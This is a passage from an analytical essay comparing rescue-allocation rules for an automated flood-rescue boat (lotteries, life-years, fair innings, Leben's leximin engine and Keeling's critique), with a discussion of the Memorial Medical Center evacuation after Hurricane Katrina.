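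Each lottery would also lead to more deaths. Over a thousand floods like this one, giving every person a ticket would mean about 355 more deaths than always going to House B. Most people seem unwilling to accept extra deaths for the sake of a lottery. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) reports a survey in which 107 of 109 members of the public would save five people over one, and the other two would toss a coin. Popular agreement doesn't refute Taurek, but an agency that programmed its boat to draw lots would struggle to justify that choice to the relatives of the people who drowned.

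### Whether the years should count

Leben summarises the principles on Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel's list as either treating people equally, favouring the worst-off or maximising total benefits. Contrary to usual practice, the three bioethicists would give scarce flu vaccine to the young and healthy before the old and sick, reasoning that the young and healthy have more years ahead of them and so more to lose. Their own system combines several of the principles rather than counting years alone.

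One reason to count life-years is that a rescue only postpones death. If one stranger would live for another week and the other for fifty years, few people would toss a coin to choose between them. The most-lives rule handles this crudely, with a cut-off. The flood table sets it at a month, so someone who survives for 31 days counts as fully saved and someone who dies after 29 days counts as lost. If the designer moved the cut-off to twenty years, the 70-year-olds and the ill man would probably all be dead by then wherever the boat went, so the most-lives rule would send it to the girl. A designer who rejects the life-years rule therefore still has to decide how long someone must live to count as saved.

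The philosopher John Harris objects to comparing people by the years they have left. On Savulescu's account of his view, a life has value because the person living it wants to go on, whatever their reasons and however long they have left. Each of us wants the longest and best life we can get, and the best chance of getting it. On this view, justice requires treating those wants equally. A 70-year-old's remaining fifteen years are all the life she has left, just as the girl's seventy-five are all she has. Harris would therefore give them equal chances, and Savulescu takes him to be committed to Taurek's coin toss as well.

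Savulescu replies with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. He thinks a self-interested person who might be either 20 or 60 would want the rescuer to save the 20-year-old, who has about 60 years left, rather than the 60-year-old, who has about 20. He uses the same thought experiment to defend saving five people over one.

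In the flood, though, his two conclusions conflict. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of the four people. Sending the boat to House A gives them an average of 13.6 more years of life but only a 30.5% chance of surviving the month. Sending it to House B gives them 8.7 more years on average and a 48% chance. Behind the veil, a self-interested person could prefer either, depending on how they feel about dying soon.

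Another reply to Harris is that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A standing rule that favours the young therefore favours nearly everybody at some time. This seems persuasive for a rule that lasts a lifetime. It works less well for people who are already 70 when their town installs the engine, and it does not address the case of people whose lives are short because of a lifelong illness.

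### A fair innings

Harris accepts one limit on equal treatment. Under his "fair innings" approach, everyone has an equal claim until they have lived a reasonable span, which he put at 70 years. People past that age have lower priority than those who have not reached it. Savulescu suggests the span might now be 80 or 85 years.

If the limit is 70, both people in House B have had their innings, and the boat would choose between the girl and the ill man. Since the approach treats everyone below the limit equally, it would ignore the difference between her 75 remaining years and his 10, and presumably toss a coin. If the limit is 80, all four people have equal claims, and House B could be chosen again. It seems hard to justify letting so much depend on whether someone has passed a particular birthday. A designer could replace the sharp limit with a gradual decline in priority, but would then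 have to decide how steep the decline should be.

The approach also conflicts with Savulescu's survey finding that people tend to favour the younger of two patients even when both would gain the same number of years. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live for another twenty years, fair innings and a life-years rule both treat them equally. Savulescu suggests that the younger one deserves more because she has had less life so far.

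Others think a death is worst when it interrupts a life that someone has already invested in. Ronald Dworkin argued that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's because it frustrates plans and attachments that an infant has not yet formed. Savulescu thinks that arguments of this kind would give the most weight to people in their thirties and forties. The flood engine would then use a larger multiplier for the ill man than for the girl, but the result would change only if it counted each of his years nearly eight times as heavily as each of hers.

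### The charge of discrimination against disabled people

Harris argues that QALYs discriminate against disabled people as well as old people. Suppose the girl in House A has a disability and the engine gives her years a quality weight of 0.4. Her score falls from 37.5 to 15, and the boat goes to House B, which scores 18. Her chance of surviving and the number of years ahead of her haven't changed, so the quality weight alone changes the decision, even though she may enjoy her life as much as any other child.

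Savulescu describes a real version of the problem. Children with Down syndrome often have heart defects, and some need a transplant. A study of major American centres found only 26 such children on their waiting lists between 1992 and 2020, although those listed did about as well as other children. Doctors had selected those 26, so the result may not hold for every child with the condition. But it suggests that many were left off the lists for reasons other than their chance of benefiting.

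Dropping the quality weights and counting plain life-years would restore the girl's score to 37.5. This protects people whose disability doesn't affect their lifespan, but many conditions also shorten life. If hers left her with fewer than 36 years, she would lose to House B even without a quality weight. The ill man already loses to House B because he has so few years left. With forty years left instead of ten, and the same survival chances, he would score 19.2 and overtake House B.

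Counting only lives removes this penalty too, though a condition that makes rescue less likely to succeed would still lower a person's score. Harris would go further and give everyone below the age limit an equal chance. Savulescu points out that babies with trisomy 18, a severe genetic condition, would then have the same claim to a scarce donor heart as a child who could live for decades with it, even though babies with the condition very often die in childhood. Harris can accept this without contradicting himself, but many people who share his objection to QALYs would find it hard to agree. Savulescu also notes that Britain's health service claims to offer equal access but judges treatments largely by their cost per QALY.

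Leben's engine leaves out remaining years by default, but he is plainly tempted to include them. In a note to his chapter on driverless cars, Leben imagines two people with survival chances of 0.5 and 0.8 and with 30 and 5 QALYs left. Multiplying gives 15 and 4, so the person who is less likely to survive has the higher score. (The example omits each person's chance without help. If the person with 30 QALYs had a 0.4 chance anyway and the other had none, the gains would be 3 and 4, and the order would reverse.)

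He thinks using QALYs is justifiable because a self-interested person behind the veil of ignorance could plausibly favour the survivor with more of them. But he expects public outrage at a machine that assigns people a value according to their health, and he worries that this comes close to ranking them by social worth. He concludes that QALYs "might be more politically risky" than bare survival chances. That risk gives a manufacturer reason to be cautious, but it doesn't settle whether life-years should count morally. If they should, an engine that omits them to avoid a scandal will sometimes save the wrong person.

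## Protecting the worst-off person: the leximin procedure

Leben's engine does not add up benefits at all, but protects whoever would do worst. If it compares chances of survival, the flood boat goes to the ill man in House C, whom both of the adding rules ranked last. (Leben would measure each person's loss instead, which changes the answer.)

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The rule comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined self-interested people agreeing on principles in an "original position", behind the veil of ignorance that Savulescu borrowed to defend saving the young. They know general facts about human life, such as that everyone needs food and that people work harder for a reward, but not their own age, ethnicity, beliefs or plans. Leben points out that nobody there would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because anyone might turn out to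 be Norwegian. People who don't know what sets them apart all have the same interests, and Leben thinks this is why the veil produces cooperation.

Rawls thought that people in the original position would judge each arrangement by how its worst-off person fares, since each of them might be that person. This is maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst individual result is best.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a self-interested person would not be so cautious. Someone with an equal chance of being any of six people should multiply each person's result by 1/6 and add the products, which gives the average. Leben introduces the idea with a dice game. A player can keep $10 or pay it for one roll of a die, which returns $120 on a four and nothing otherwise. The roll is worth $20 on average, so Leben thinks the player should pay. He then uses the same figures for six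 people.

| Arrangement | Worst result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units for each of six people | 10 | 10 |
| 120 units for one person, nothing for five | 0 | 20 |

Maximin selects the first arrangement and Harsanyi's rule selects the second. When the number of people is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total, so Harsanyi's argument supports maximizing the total.

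Leben accepts that people in the original position should maximise expected value, but he denies that they know the odds. Behind what he calls a "thick" veil, they know that somebody gets 120 units and somebody gets nothing, but not how many people get each. They therefore cannot calculate expected value, and he thinks the safest course is to make the worst result as good as possible. He also thinks a thick veil is better at making people take everyone's interests seriously. If they know that one citizen in fifty is paralysed, they can dismiss paralysis as a 2% risk, but they cannot do so if they have no idea how many are paralysed.

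Harsanyi's method is less risky than it appears from the table. A person's first ten units might provide food and medicine, and the next hundred might provide comforts. If the value of a share is the square root of the number of units in it, the average value is 3.2 in the equal arrangement and 1.8 in the unequal one, so a person who averages values would also choose the equal arrangement.

This kind of caution makes no difference in a rescue, because each person either lives or dies. Someone who might be any of the four people in the flood has a 48% chance of survival if the boat goes to House B and a 30% chance if it goes to House C. If all they want is to survive the month, they will choose House B however much they dislike risk. The case for maximin in a rescue therefore depends heavily on hiding how many people are in each house. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* discusses a related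 argument that also starts from rational self-interest but leads to a different rule, that driverless cars should minimise harm. The article goes on to criticise this conclusion.

### From maximin to leximin

Maximin cannot choose between results of (3, 5) and (3, 6) for two people, because the worst result is 3 in both. Yet the second is better for one person and no worse for the other. Leximin adds a procedure for ties:

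1. Find the lowest value in each row.
2. Keep the rows whose lowest value is highest, and discard the others.
3. If one row is left, choose it.
4. If several rows are left, delete one copy of the tied value from each and go back to step 1.
5. If the rows have no values left, draw lots between them.

The engine reaches step 5 only when the remaining rows contain the same values in a different order, such as (8, 6, 3) and (3, 8, 6).

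Step 4 deletes only one copy of the tied value. Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) used an earlier version of the rule that deleted every copy. He later named that version Maximin+ and compared it with the one-copy version.

| Choice | Maximin+ | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −8, −8) or (−8, 2, 8) | The first, because 3 beats 2 | The second, because 2 beats the remaining −8 |
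| One person loses nothing and five lose 99, or one loses 99 and five lose nothing | Draws lots | The second |
| (1, 2, 2) or (1, 1, 2) | Draws lots | The first |

The last choice shows why Leben dropped Maximin+. The procedure deletes one 1 from the first row and two from the second, leaving only 2s in both, so it treats the rows as equal. But the second person gets 2 in the first row and only 1 in the second, while everyone else gets the same result in both. An engine that draws lots here will leave the second person worse off half the time.

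Economists call a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off a Pareto improvement. Leben proves that when one row is a Pareto improvement on another, leximin always selects the improved row. If row A is a Pareto improvement on row B and the values in each are sorted from lowest to highest, every value in row A is at least as high as the value in the same place in row B, and at least one is higher. Leximin compares the sorted rows from the lowest value up and selects the row with the higher value at the first difference, which must be row A.

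The proof is a good reason to prefer leximin to Maximin+, but not to prefer it to adding, because a total also rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Leben also argues that adding fails to produce cooperation in some games where leximin succeeds. This argument matters less in a flood, where no destination for the boat is better for everyone than another.

Dropping Maximin+ also weakens the argument from the thick veil. To delete one copy of a tied value, an engine needs the number of people who share it, and the thick veil hides that number. Someone who knew only that each row contained some 1s and some 2s could not tell (1, 2, 2) from (1, 1, 2). Leben still believes that Rawls would have favoured Maximin+. He defends counting ties with his version of Scanlon's argument about Ben. That argument seems sound, but if people in the original position may count how many share a loss, it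 is hard to see why they may not use the same count to work out their own odds, as Harsanyi wanted.

### Two errors to fix before running it

Leben prints the procedure as pseudocode in his endnotes, but the pseudocode fails on rescues. One routine finds the lowest value in each row. A second looks for the highest of these minimums, starting from 0 and switching to any larger number it finds. It then replaces every minimum below the highest with −1 to mark that row as eliminated. If exactly one row has a value above −1, the program chooses it.

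This works for survival chances, which are never negative. But the engine is meant to work on changes from people's prior state, and in a rescue somebody usually loses whatever the rescuer does. In one of Leben's examples, a sick person and two healthy people need help. Putting the sick person first results in changes of (0, −50, −50), and putting the healthy people first results in (−80, 0, 0). By his rule the sick person should come first, because the worst change is then −50 rather than −80.

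| Version of the code | Value kept for "sick first" | Value kept for "healthy first" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −1 | −1 | No choice |
| Starts from the first minimum, marks losers −1 | −50 | −1 | No choice |
| Starts from −∞, marks losers −∞ | −50 | −∞ | Sick first |

The printed program marks both rows as losers and stops, because neither minimum is above 0. Changing only the starting value is not enough, because the program then checks for a value above the marker, −1, and −50 is below it. The marker could also be confused with a real result, a loss of one percentage point. The fix is to use minus infinity as both the starting value and the marker, and to check for values above minus infinity.

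A programmer could also sort each row from lowest to highest and compare the sorted rows from the left, as a dictionary orders words. This gives the same result as leximin without any marker, though the program still has to draw lots if the sorted rows are identical. Either way, someone should test the program on tables of losses, because the printed code might give a boat no instruction and leave it at its mooring.

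The second error is in an example with several stages. A chess program will give up its queen if that leads to a win. Leben does not want an ethics engine to sacrifice people this way, so the engine scores every stage of a route, including the last. It lists the worst individual result at each stage as a path, then compares the paths using leximin.

| Path | Worst result at each stage | Lowest value on the path |
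|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, −13 | −13 |
| 2 | 4, 9, −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5, −33, 8 | −33 |
| 5 | 5, −33, 15 | −33 |
| 6 | 5, −8, −1 | −8 |

Path 5 has the best ending, but it loses because one person's value falls to −33 along the way. Leben names path 2 the winner, "with the highest minimum value of 4", but path 2's lowest value is −1. Path 3 is the one with a minimum of 4, so he probably wrote down the wrong path. A tester who checked a program against the printed answer would reject a correct program.

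Even when the arithmetic is right, the method has a weakness because it records the worst result at each stage but not whose result it is. If a boat could make three trips, the method might not distinguish a plan that kept the same person waiting in danger each time from one in which three people took turns.

### What leximin does in the flood

The flood table gives these chances of survival, sorted from lowest to highest in each row.

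| Action | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to House A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Go to House B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go to House C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Leximin chooses House C at the first comparison, because 0.10 is higher than 0.02. If the boat could not reach House C, the other two rows would tie at 0.02. The engine would then delete that value from both, compare 0.30 with 0.10, and send the boat to the girl. The two 70-year-olds come last in both cases, although sending the boat to them would save the most lives. Over a thousand floods like this one, always going to House C would mean about 720 more deaths than always going to House B.

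A defender of leximin can reply that the ill man has the strongest complaint. If the boat goes elsewhere, he has a 2% chance of living, whereas if it comes for him, everyone has a better chance than that. The reply has some force when the boat raises his chance to 50%. But suppose he were so ill that the boat could raise his chance only to 3%. The lowest value in the row for House C would then be 0.03, which is higher than 0.02, so the boat would still go to him. The engine would give up 1.20 expected lives to gain 0.01, and the man would almost certainly die anyway.

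### When two losses are almost equal

Under leximin, the number of people matters only when losses are exactly equal. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person, who would otherwise lose 99.1 points of survival chance, or five others, who would each lose 99.0. If the rescuer saves the five, the worst loss is 99.1. If the rescuer saves the one, the worst loss is 99.0, so leximin requires saving the one. If all six faced a loss of 99.0, it would require saving the five.

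The triage robots described earlier are far too imprecise to measure a difference of 0.1 points. Leben's examples contain many ties because he gives everyone in danger the same round number, usually 99. Real estimates would rarely match exactly, so his engine would seldom reach the step at which it saves the larger group.

Ordinary computer arithmetic can also break a tie that should exist. With the usual way of storing decimals, a computer calculates 0.3 − 0.2 as 0.09999999999999998 and 0.2 − 0.1 as 0.1. The engine could therefore calculate slightly different losses for two people who had each lost ten points, and choose between them or their groups because of a rounding error.

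An obvious remedy is to treat values within, say, one point of each other as equal, but this can make the engine's rankings inconsistent. Take three possible rescues and three people, with survival chances in per cent.

| Rescue | Lowest | Second | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10.0 | 80 | 80 |
| Y | 10.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 11.6 | 20 | 20 |

The lowest values in X and Y are within a point of each other, so the engine compares the next-lowest values and ranks X above Y. In the same way, it ranks Y above Z. But the lowest values in X and Z are 1.6 points apart, so it ranks Z above X. Every rescue therefore loses to one of the others. If the engine compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so who is saved depends on the order of comparison.

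The engine could instead compare all three rows at once and keep each one whose minimum is within a point of the highest minimum. That leaves Y and Z, and Y wins. But if Z became impossible, perhaps because a bridge had collapsed, the engine would switch from Y to X, even though it would not have chosen Z anyway.

Sorting values into fixed bands avoids both problems. If the engine rounds every loss to a whole number, 99.1 and 99.0 both become 99, so it saves the five. The rankings are consistent, but a small difference can still decide the outcome near the edge of a band, since 99.6 rounds to 100 and 99.4 rounds to 99. Rounding can also hide a Pareto improvement, so the engine should first remove any row that is worse for someone and better for no one.

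The width of the bands also matters. In the flood, bands of 20 points starting at zero would put 0.02 and 0.10 in the same band, and the boat would go to the girl instead of the ill man. If her chance with the boat were 0.59 instead of 0.60, the engine would draw lots between them. Bands therefore seem better than no tolerance, but somebody has to choose their width before the emergency and check how often the choice changes who is rescued.

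### Keeling's objections

*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, criticises the 2017 version of the rule, which Leben designed for driverless cars. Keeling credits the rule with producing a decision for every collision and turning a moral theory other than utilitarianism into something a programmer can use, but he doubts that Rawls's arguments support it.

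Rawls used maximin to choose between principles for a whole society. As Keeling notes, he denied that it was a general rule for decisions under risk, and wrote that such a proposal "would be simply irrational". He thought it made sense only under three conditions. First, the people choosing do not know how likely they are to be in each position. Second, they care much more about securing a guaranteed minimum than about gaining more, which is reasonable if that minimum is satisfactory. Third, the other options could leave them far below that minimum.

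Keeling argues that a car collision meets none of these conditions, and the flood meets none of them either. The engine knows how many people are in each house. The highest chance of survival it can guarantee is 10%, which is not satisfactory, and the other options guarantee 2%, which is not much worse.

Leben could meet the first condition by hiding the numbers, but Keeling thinks this rigs the result. In one of his cases, a car will kill its passenger and four pedestrians if it goes straight on, but only the passenger if it swerves. People who do not know how many will die see a certain death either way, so the 2017 rule chooses at random. Swerving is a Pareto improvement, and leximin would choose it if the numbers were restored. Leben's later change of rule therefore handles this case, but it gives up the ignorance that was supposed to justify maximin.

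Keeling then sets three challenges that do not depend on reading Rawls. In the first, a car can swerve left, which will certainly leave its passenger with a lifelong debilitating injury, or right, which carries a 1% risk of killing the passenger and a 99% chance of no harm. The rule looks only at survival, so it chooses the injury, and it would do the same if the risk of death were 0.01%. This conflicts with a standard condition on rational preference. If a person prefers being unharmed to being injured, and being injured to dying, then there is some probability of death ε, greater than zero, for which

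injury ≺ [ε × death + (1 − ε) × unharmed]

where ≺ means that the person prefers what is on the right. In other words, some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking to avoid a certain injury. Leben's rule never allows it, so it sometimes makes a choice to which the passenger could not rationally agree. Keeling suggests working out the expected value of each action for each person, injuries included, and only then protecting whoever does worst.

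Leben partly answers this objection in his book by having the engine also count lost opportunity. A debilitating injury might take away most of someone's opportunities, a much bigger loss than one point of survival chance, so the engine would take the risk. But in his chapter on cars he goes back to a single scale based on survival, and the objection still holds there.

The second challenge concerns the number of people harmed. If the car swerves left, its passenger will certainly die and twenty pedestrians will be unharmed. If it swerves right, the passenger has a 99% chance of dying and all twenty pedestrians will suffer lifelong injuries. Under Leben's rule, the car swerves right, however many pedestrians would be injured. According to Keeling, Leben replies that such cases are unlikely and that he would always rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the person who dies.

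The second reply leaves out how little the passenger gains. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 21 people has a 4.76% chance of dying if the car swerves left and a 4.71% chance if it swerves right. To reduce their risk of death by 0.05 percentage points, they would have to accept a 95% chance of a lifelong injury. Keeling adds that a twenty-first pedestrian could complain that her injury made no difference to the decision. He would rather lose a limb than die, but he does not think this justifies removing a limb from everyone on Earth to prevent one death.

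Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that such unlikely cases can test a moral rule even if they never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law in physics, which shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. In the less exotic flood case, a boat makes the same kind of mistake if it abandons three people to raise a fourth person's chance from 2% to 3%.

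The third challenge is an attempt to show that accepting both survival chances and maximin leads to a different rule. A car can swerve left or right, or use a weighted lottery to decide.

| Action | Anne's chance of survival | Bob's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 0% | 70% |
| Swerve right | 60% | 1% |
| Lottery: left 45.7% of the time, right 54.3% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

Leben's rule requires swerving right, because the worst-off person then has a 1% chance of survival, compared with 0% if the car swerves left. A lottery between the two options raises the worst-off person's chance to 32.6%. Keeling sets the lottery's probabilities so that both people have the same chance of survival. If x is the probability of swerving left, then 0.7x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.6(1 − x), so x is about 0.457. Leben already lets his engine draw lots in a tie, so he cannot easily object to lotteries as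 such.

The flood has the same structure. Going to House C guarantees everyone at least a 10% chance of survival, but the equal-chances lottery from the previous section gives everyone about 30%. The lottery also saves very slightly more lives than always going to House C. A designer who wants to make the lowest chance as high as possible should therefore include lotteries among the engine's options.

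Leben could answer that a lottery only delays the problem. Once the engine has drawn House A, the ill man's chance is 2% again, and he may not care that it was 30% a moment earlier. Whether that earlier chance counts as something he received is much the same question that Taurek and his critics disagreed about. Some members of the public seem to think it does. In *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims*, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) ran three experiments on simplified driverless-car crashes and found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. The support persisted when they reworded the cases and when they offered other rules based on chance. However, almost nobody in Savulescu's survey wanted a coin toss. The setting may explain the difference, since in a crash one group is riding in the machine that makes the choice. If so, the survey is probably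 the better guide to what flood victims would want from a rescue boat.

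## What counts as being worst off

Applying leximin to chances of survival sent the flood boat to the ill man. Leben's engine applies the same procedure to each person's loss, which would send the boat to the girl. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore requires deciding what makes one person worse off than another. The list of rescue principles that Leben takes from Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel gives sickest first, oldest first and youngest first as ways of saving the worst-off. In the flood, each of these would send the boat to a different house.

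### Four readings of "worst-off"

| Who is worst off | Familiar version | In the flood | Boat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has the lowest chance of survival now | Sickest first | The ill man, at 0.02 | House C |
| Whoever stands to lose most from their prior state | Leben's rule | The girl, who would lose 0.90 | House A |
| Whoever had the worst health before the emergency | Help for the chronically ill | The ill man, at 0.50 | House C |
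| Whoever has lived the fewest years | Youngest first | The girl, at 8 | House A |

"Oldest first" is probably a rough substitute for one of the readings based on health, since old people tend to be frail.

Sickest first and helping the chronically ill both send the boat to the man here, but only because of his numbers. Suppose his house stood on slightly higher ground, so that his chance of surviving without the boat was 0.15. The girl's 0.10 would then be the lowest chance, and sickest first would send the boat to her. Helping the chronically ill would still send it to him, because higher ground doesn't change how ill he was before the flood.

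Leben's rule and youngest first can also lead to different choices. If the girl had a heart condition that had already cut her chance of surviving the month to 0.60, being left behind would lower that chance by 0.50. It would lower each 70-year-old's chance by 0.65, so Leben's rule would send the boat to House B, while youngest first would still send it to the girl.

In *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture on how to distribute benefits, Parfit distinguishes people whose lives as a whole are worse, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. He imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and giving the same number of poor people seaside holidays. Everyone involved would prefer the holiday to that much relief. Choosing to treat the illness would therefore give a smaller benefit to people who are better off, because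 their pain seems more urgent. Parfit doesn't find that choice absurd, but he sets it aside and assumes that priority belongs to worse-off people rather than to urgent needs.

Rescue services mostly go by urgency. Lifeguards do not ask which swimmer has had the harder life, because they seldom have time to find out and would often guess wrong. An engine with access to medical records could consider people's whole lives, so its designer has to decide whether it should. Saving the youngest first is the easiest whole-life rule to apply because it needs only a date of birth, but it is crude. A man who has spent most of his forty years in hospital may have had a worse life than a healthy woman of thirty. Savulescu reports that sparing the young was the third-strongest preference in the Moral Machine data, but that some societies, such as those in East Asia, show no such preference.

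### Leben's four rescues

Leben works through four rescues and measures losses in percentage points of survival chance. Each bracket in the table lists the lone person's loss first.

| Rescue | If the rescuer helps the lone person | If the rescuer helps the other side | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or one other, with equal losses | (0, −99) | (−99, 0) | Draws lots |
| One person or two others, with equal losses | (0, −99, −99) | (−99, 0, 0) | The two others |
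| One sick person or two healthy people who can wait | (0, −50, −50) | (−80, 0, 0) | The sick person |
| One sick person or two healthy people who cannot wait | (0, −99, −99) | (−30, 0, 0) | The healthy people |

When one person faces the same loss as two others, the first comparison is a tie and the second favours saving the pair.

When the healthy people can wait, the sick person's loss of 80 takes priority over their losses of 50 each. Leben compares this with American policy in the H1N1 flu epidemic of 2009, which gave priority to pregnant women, children, the elderly and people with health conditions that made flu more dangerous. He suspects that most epidemics and rescues are like this, because healthy people usually lose less by waiting.

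When nobody can wait, the order reverses. The sick person and the healthy people will all die without help, but she had only a 30% chance of survival to begin with, so she can't lose more than 30 points. By the same reasoning, the sick person who lost 80 points must have had at least an 80% chance beforehand, so she can't have been desperately ill. Leben calls his rule for that case "save the most vulnerable", but it protects the people whose chances the emergency reduces most and does little for those who were already close to death. In the flood, the ill man can never lose more than 0.50, while each 70-year-old loses 0.65 if the boat goes elsewhere.

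Leben accepts this consequence. He writes that when nobody can wait, his engine would let "potentially indefinite numbers" of sick people die to save one person who is younger and healthier. (His table contains no ages, so "younger" is an addition.) Suppose the engine must choose between one healthy person with a 99% chance of survival if rescued and a hundred sick people with a 30% chance each. The largest loss to any one person is 30 percentage points if it saves the healthy person and 99 if it saves the hundred. The engine therefore saves the healthy person, which gives up 30 expected survivors to gain 0.99. Even with only four sick people, its choice results in fewer expected survivors, 0.99 instead of 1.2.

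This result comes from measuring loss, not from leximin alone. If the engine compared final chances of survival instead, it would save the sick. At least one person would have zero chance whichever choice it made, so it would delete one zero from each row and compare the rest. Saving the hundred would leave nobody else at zero, whereas saving the healthy person would leave ninety-nine others there.

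Leben's reason for measuring change comes from a different kind of case. One person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action would leave all six with 30. Another would leave the first person with 99 and the others with 10. The equal division is better for the worst-off if we judge by where people end up, but it takes 60 units from one person. Leben prefers the other action, which benefits everyone, because he thinks it wrong to make one person worse off to improve the condition of others.

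That seems a good reason not to take health away from people, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving the chronically ill behind in a flood. If the boat goes to House C, the girl's chance of survival stays at 0.10, but the river, not the crew, lowered it from 1.00.

### When the loss begins

Leben says the engine should subtract a person's "current state" from their predicted state. His tables take the current state to be the person's state before the emergency. But by the time the boat sets out, the flood has already happened, and a person's current chance of survival is arguably what it would be if no boat came. Measured against that chance, nobody loses anything and the people the boat reaches gain.

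| What leximin compares | Worst result, House A | Worst result, House B | Worst result, House C | Boat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | House C |
| Change since before the flood | −0.65 | −0.90 | −0.90 | House A |
| Change since the boat set out | 0 | 0 | 0 | House B, after ties |

In the last row, every destination leaves at least two people with no gain. After the engine deletes two zeros from each set of results, the next-lowest gain is 0.60 for House B and zero for the others. So the same predictions and procedure can send the boat to any of the three houses, depending on where the designer starts measuring, a problem the adding rules did not have.

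Measuring from when the boat sets out is the hardest of the three to defend as a concern for the worst-off. It gives a zero to everyone the boat does not reach, whether their chance of survival is 2% or 30%, so it doesn't show who is in the most danger. Measuring from before the flood at least counts the girl's fall from perfect safety to a 10% chance of survival. But her position seems worse than the ill man's in large part because she could lose 75 years of life, and the payoff table leaves those years out.

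### The evacuation of Memorial Medical Center

Leben's real example of a rescue in which nobody can wait is Memorial Medical Center, the New Orleans hospital cut off by Hurricane Katrina. By his account, the staff started evacuating the sickest patients first but soon reversed the order when they saw that healthy people might die as a result. He considers this the same switch his engine makes when waiting becomes fatal. The engine puts the healthiest first in that kind of catastrophe, though he says people still debate whether Memorial was one.

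Fink (2009), the journalist whose later book Leben relied on, gives a more detailed account in an investigation for ProPublica and *The New York Times Magazine*. On Tuesday 30 August, as the water rose, a group of doctors agreed to evacuate newborns in intensive care, pregnant women and critically ill adults first, because the heat would put them at great risk. They also decided that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders would go last. The backup generators failed early on Wednesday. Later that morning, staff sorted more than 100 remaining patients into three numbered groups. Those who could sit up or walk were 1s and would go first, sicker patients were 2s, and the very ill and those with do-not-resuscitate orders were 3s and would go last.

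This fits Leben's interpretation only in part. The decision to put the very ill last came on Wednesday, when conditions were desperate. But the doctors decided to hold back patients with do-not-resuscitate orders on Tuesday, when they expected rescuers to take everyone out within a few hours. Their reason, that these patients had least to lose, sounds like Leben's rule, but under that rule they would be held back only in a more extreme emergency.

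Tuesday's two decisions also used different ideas of who was worst off. Intensive-care patients went first because they were in the most danger, and patients with do-not-resuscitate orders went last because they supposedly had less to lose. Some patients belonged to both groups. Texas Public Radio's *During Katrina, 'Memorial' Doctors Chose Who Lived, Who Died* (2013), an interview with Fink, mentions a woman in intensive care who stayed behind because she had such an order.

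Leben's rule needs an estimate of each patient's chance of survival, and a do-not-resuscitate order is a poor substitute for one. Fink describes Vera LeBlanc, an 82-year-old recovering from cancer surgery, who had been admitted with such an order several times over more than a decade. Her son took her away on an airboat after doctors told him she could not leave. Another patient's daughter begged staff to cancel her mother's order and was told that no doctor was available to do it. Leben's consent step would have let the mother revise her own column of the payoff table, if she was able to and someone was there to record her changes.

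The order of evacuation also depended on a forecast of whether more helicopters would come. Suppose a healthy patient had a 99% chance of survival before the storm and a sick patient had 60%. Suppose also that anyone who misses the last helicopter dies. If no more helicopters are coming, staying would lower the healthy patient's chance by 99 percentage points and the sick patient's by 60, so Leben's rule puts the healthy patient first. If another will come tomorrow, waiting might lower the healthy patient's chance by 5 points and the sick patient's by 40, so the rule puts the sick patient first. With these invented figures, the order changes when the chance of another helicopter passes about 53%. Exhausted doctors with poor communications could hardly have estimated that chance so precisely.

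Helicopters returned in large numbers on Thursday morning. Fink found evidence that staff injected at least 17 patients with morphine, a sedative, or both while rescuers were emptying the hospital. State agents later arrested a doctor and two nurses over four of the deaths. A grand jury declined to indict the doctor, who has said she was trying to relieve pain. Leben thinks most of the public anger concerned these allegations rather than the order of evacuation, and he says his engine would never allow euthanasia without consent.

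Fink warns that staff can easily forget to reassess patients they have already ranked. Rodney Scott, a heart patient who weighed more than 300 pounds, was to leave last because staff were passing stretchers through a hole in a wall and he might get stuck in it. When a senior doctor touched Scott to check whether he was dead, Scott told him to look after somebody else. Scott was still alive four years later. An engine could recalculate everybody's losses before each flight, provided that someone kept giving it new information.

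### Counting benefits to the worse-off for more

Leximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little they gain and however much others lose. Parfit's lecture sets out a milder position, which he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small one to someone worse off.

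The Priority View differs from valuing equality because it depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms, not relative to other people. Parfit compares it to breathing at high altitude. People up a mountain find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

The difference shows in what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, a loss to the better-off that reduces it must be an improvement in one way, even if nobody benefits. In the flood, the gap between the highest and lowest chance of survival is 28 points if the boat stays ashore and 88 points if it goes to House B. An engine programmed only to minimise inequality would keep the boat ashore. Parfit points out that egalitarians usually care about benefits too, so they would launch it. But they would have to accept that launching it sacrifices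 something good, whereas someone who holds the Priority View would not.

To use priority weighting, an engine passes each person's result through a curve before adding:

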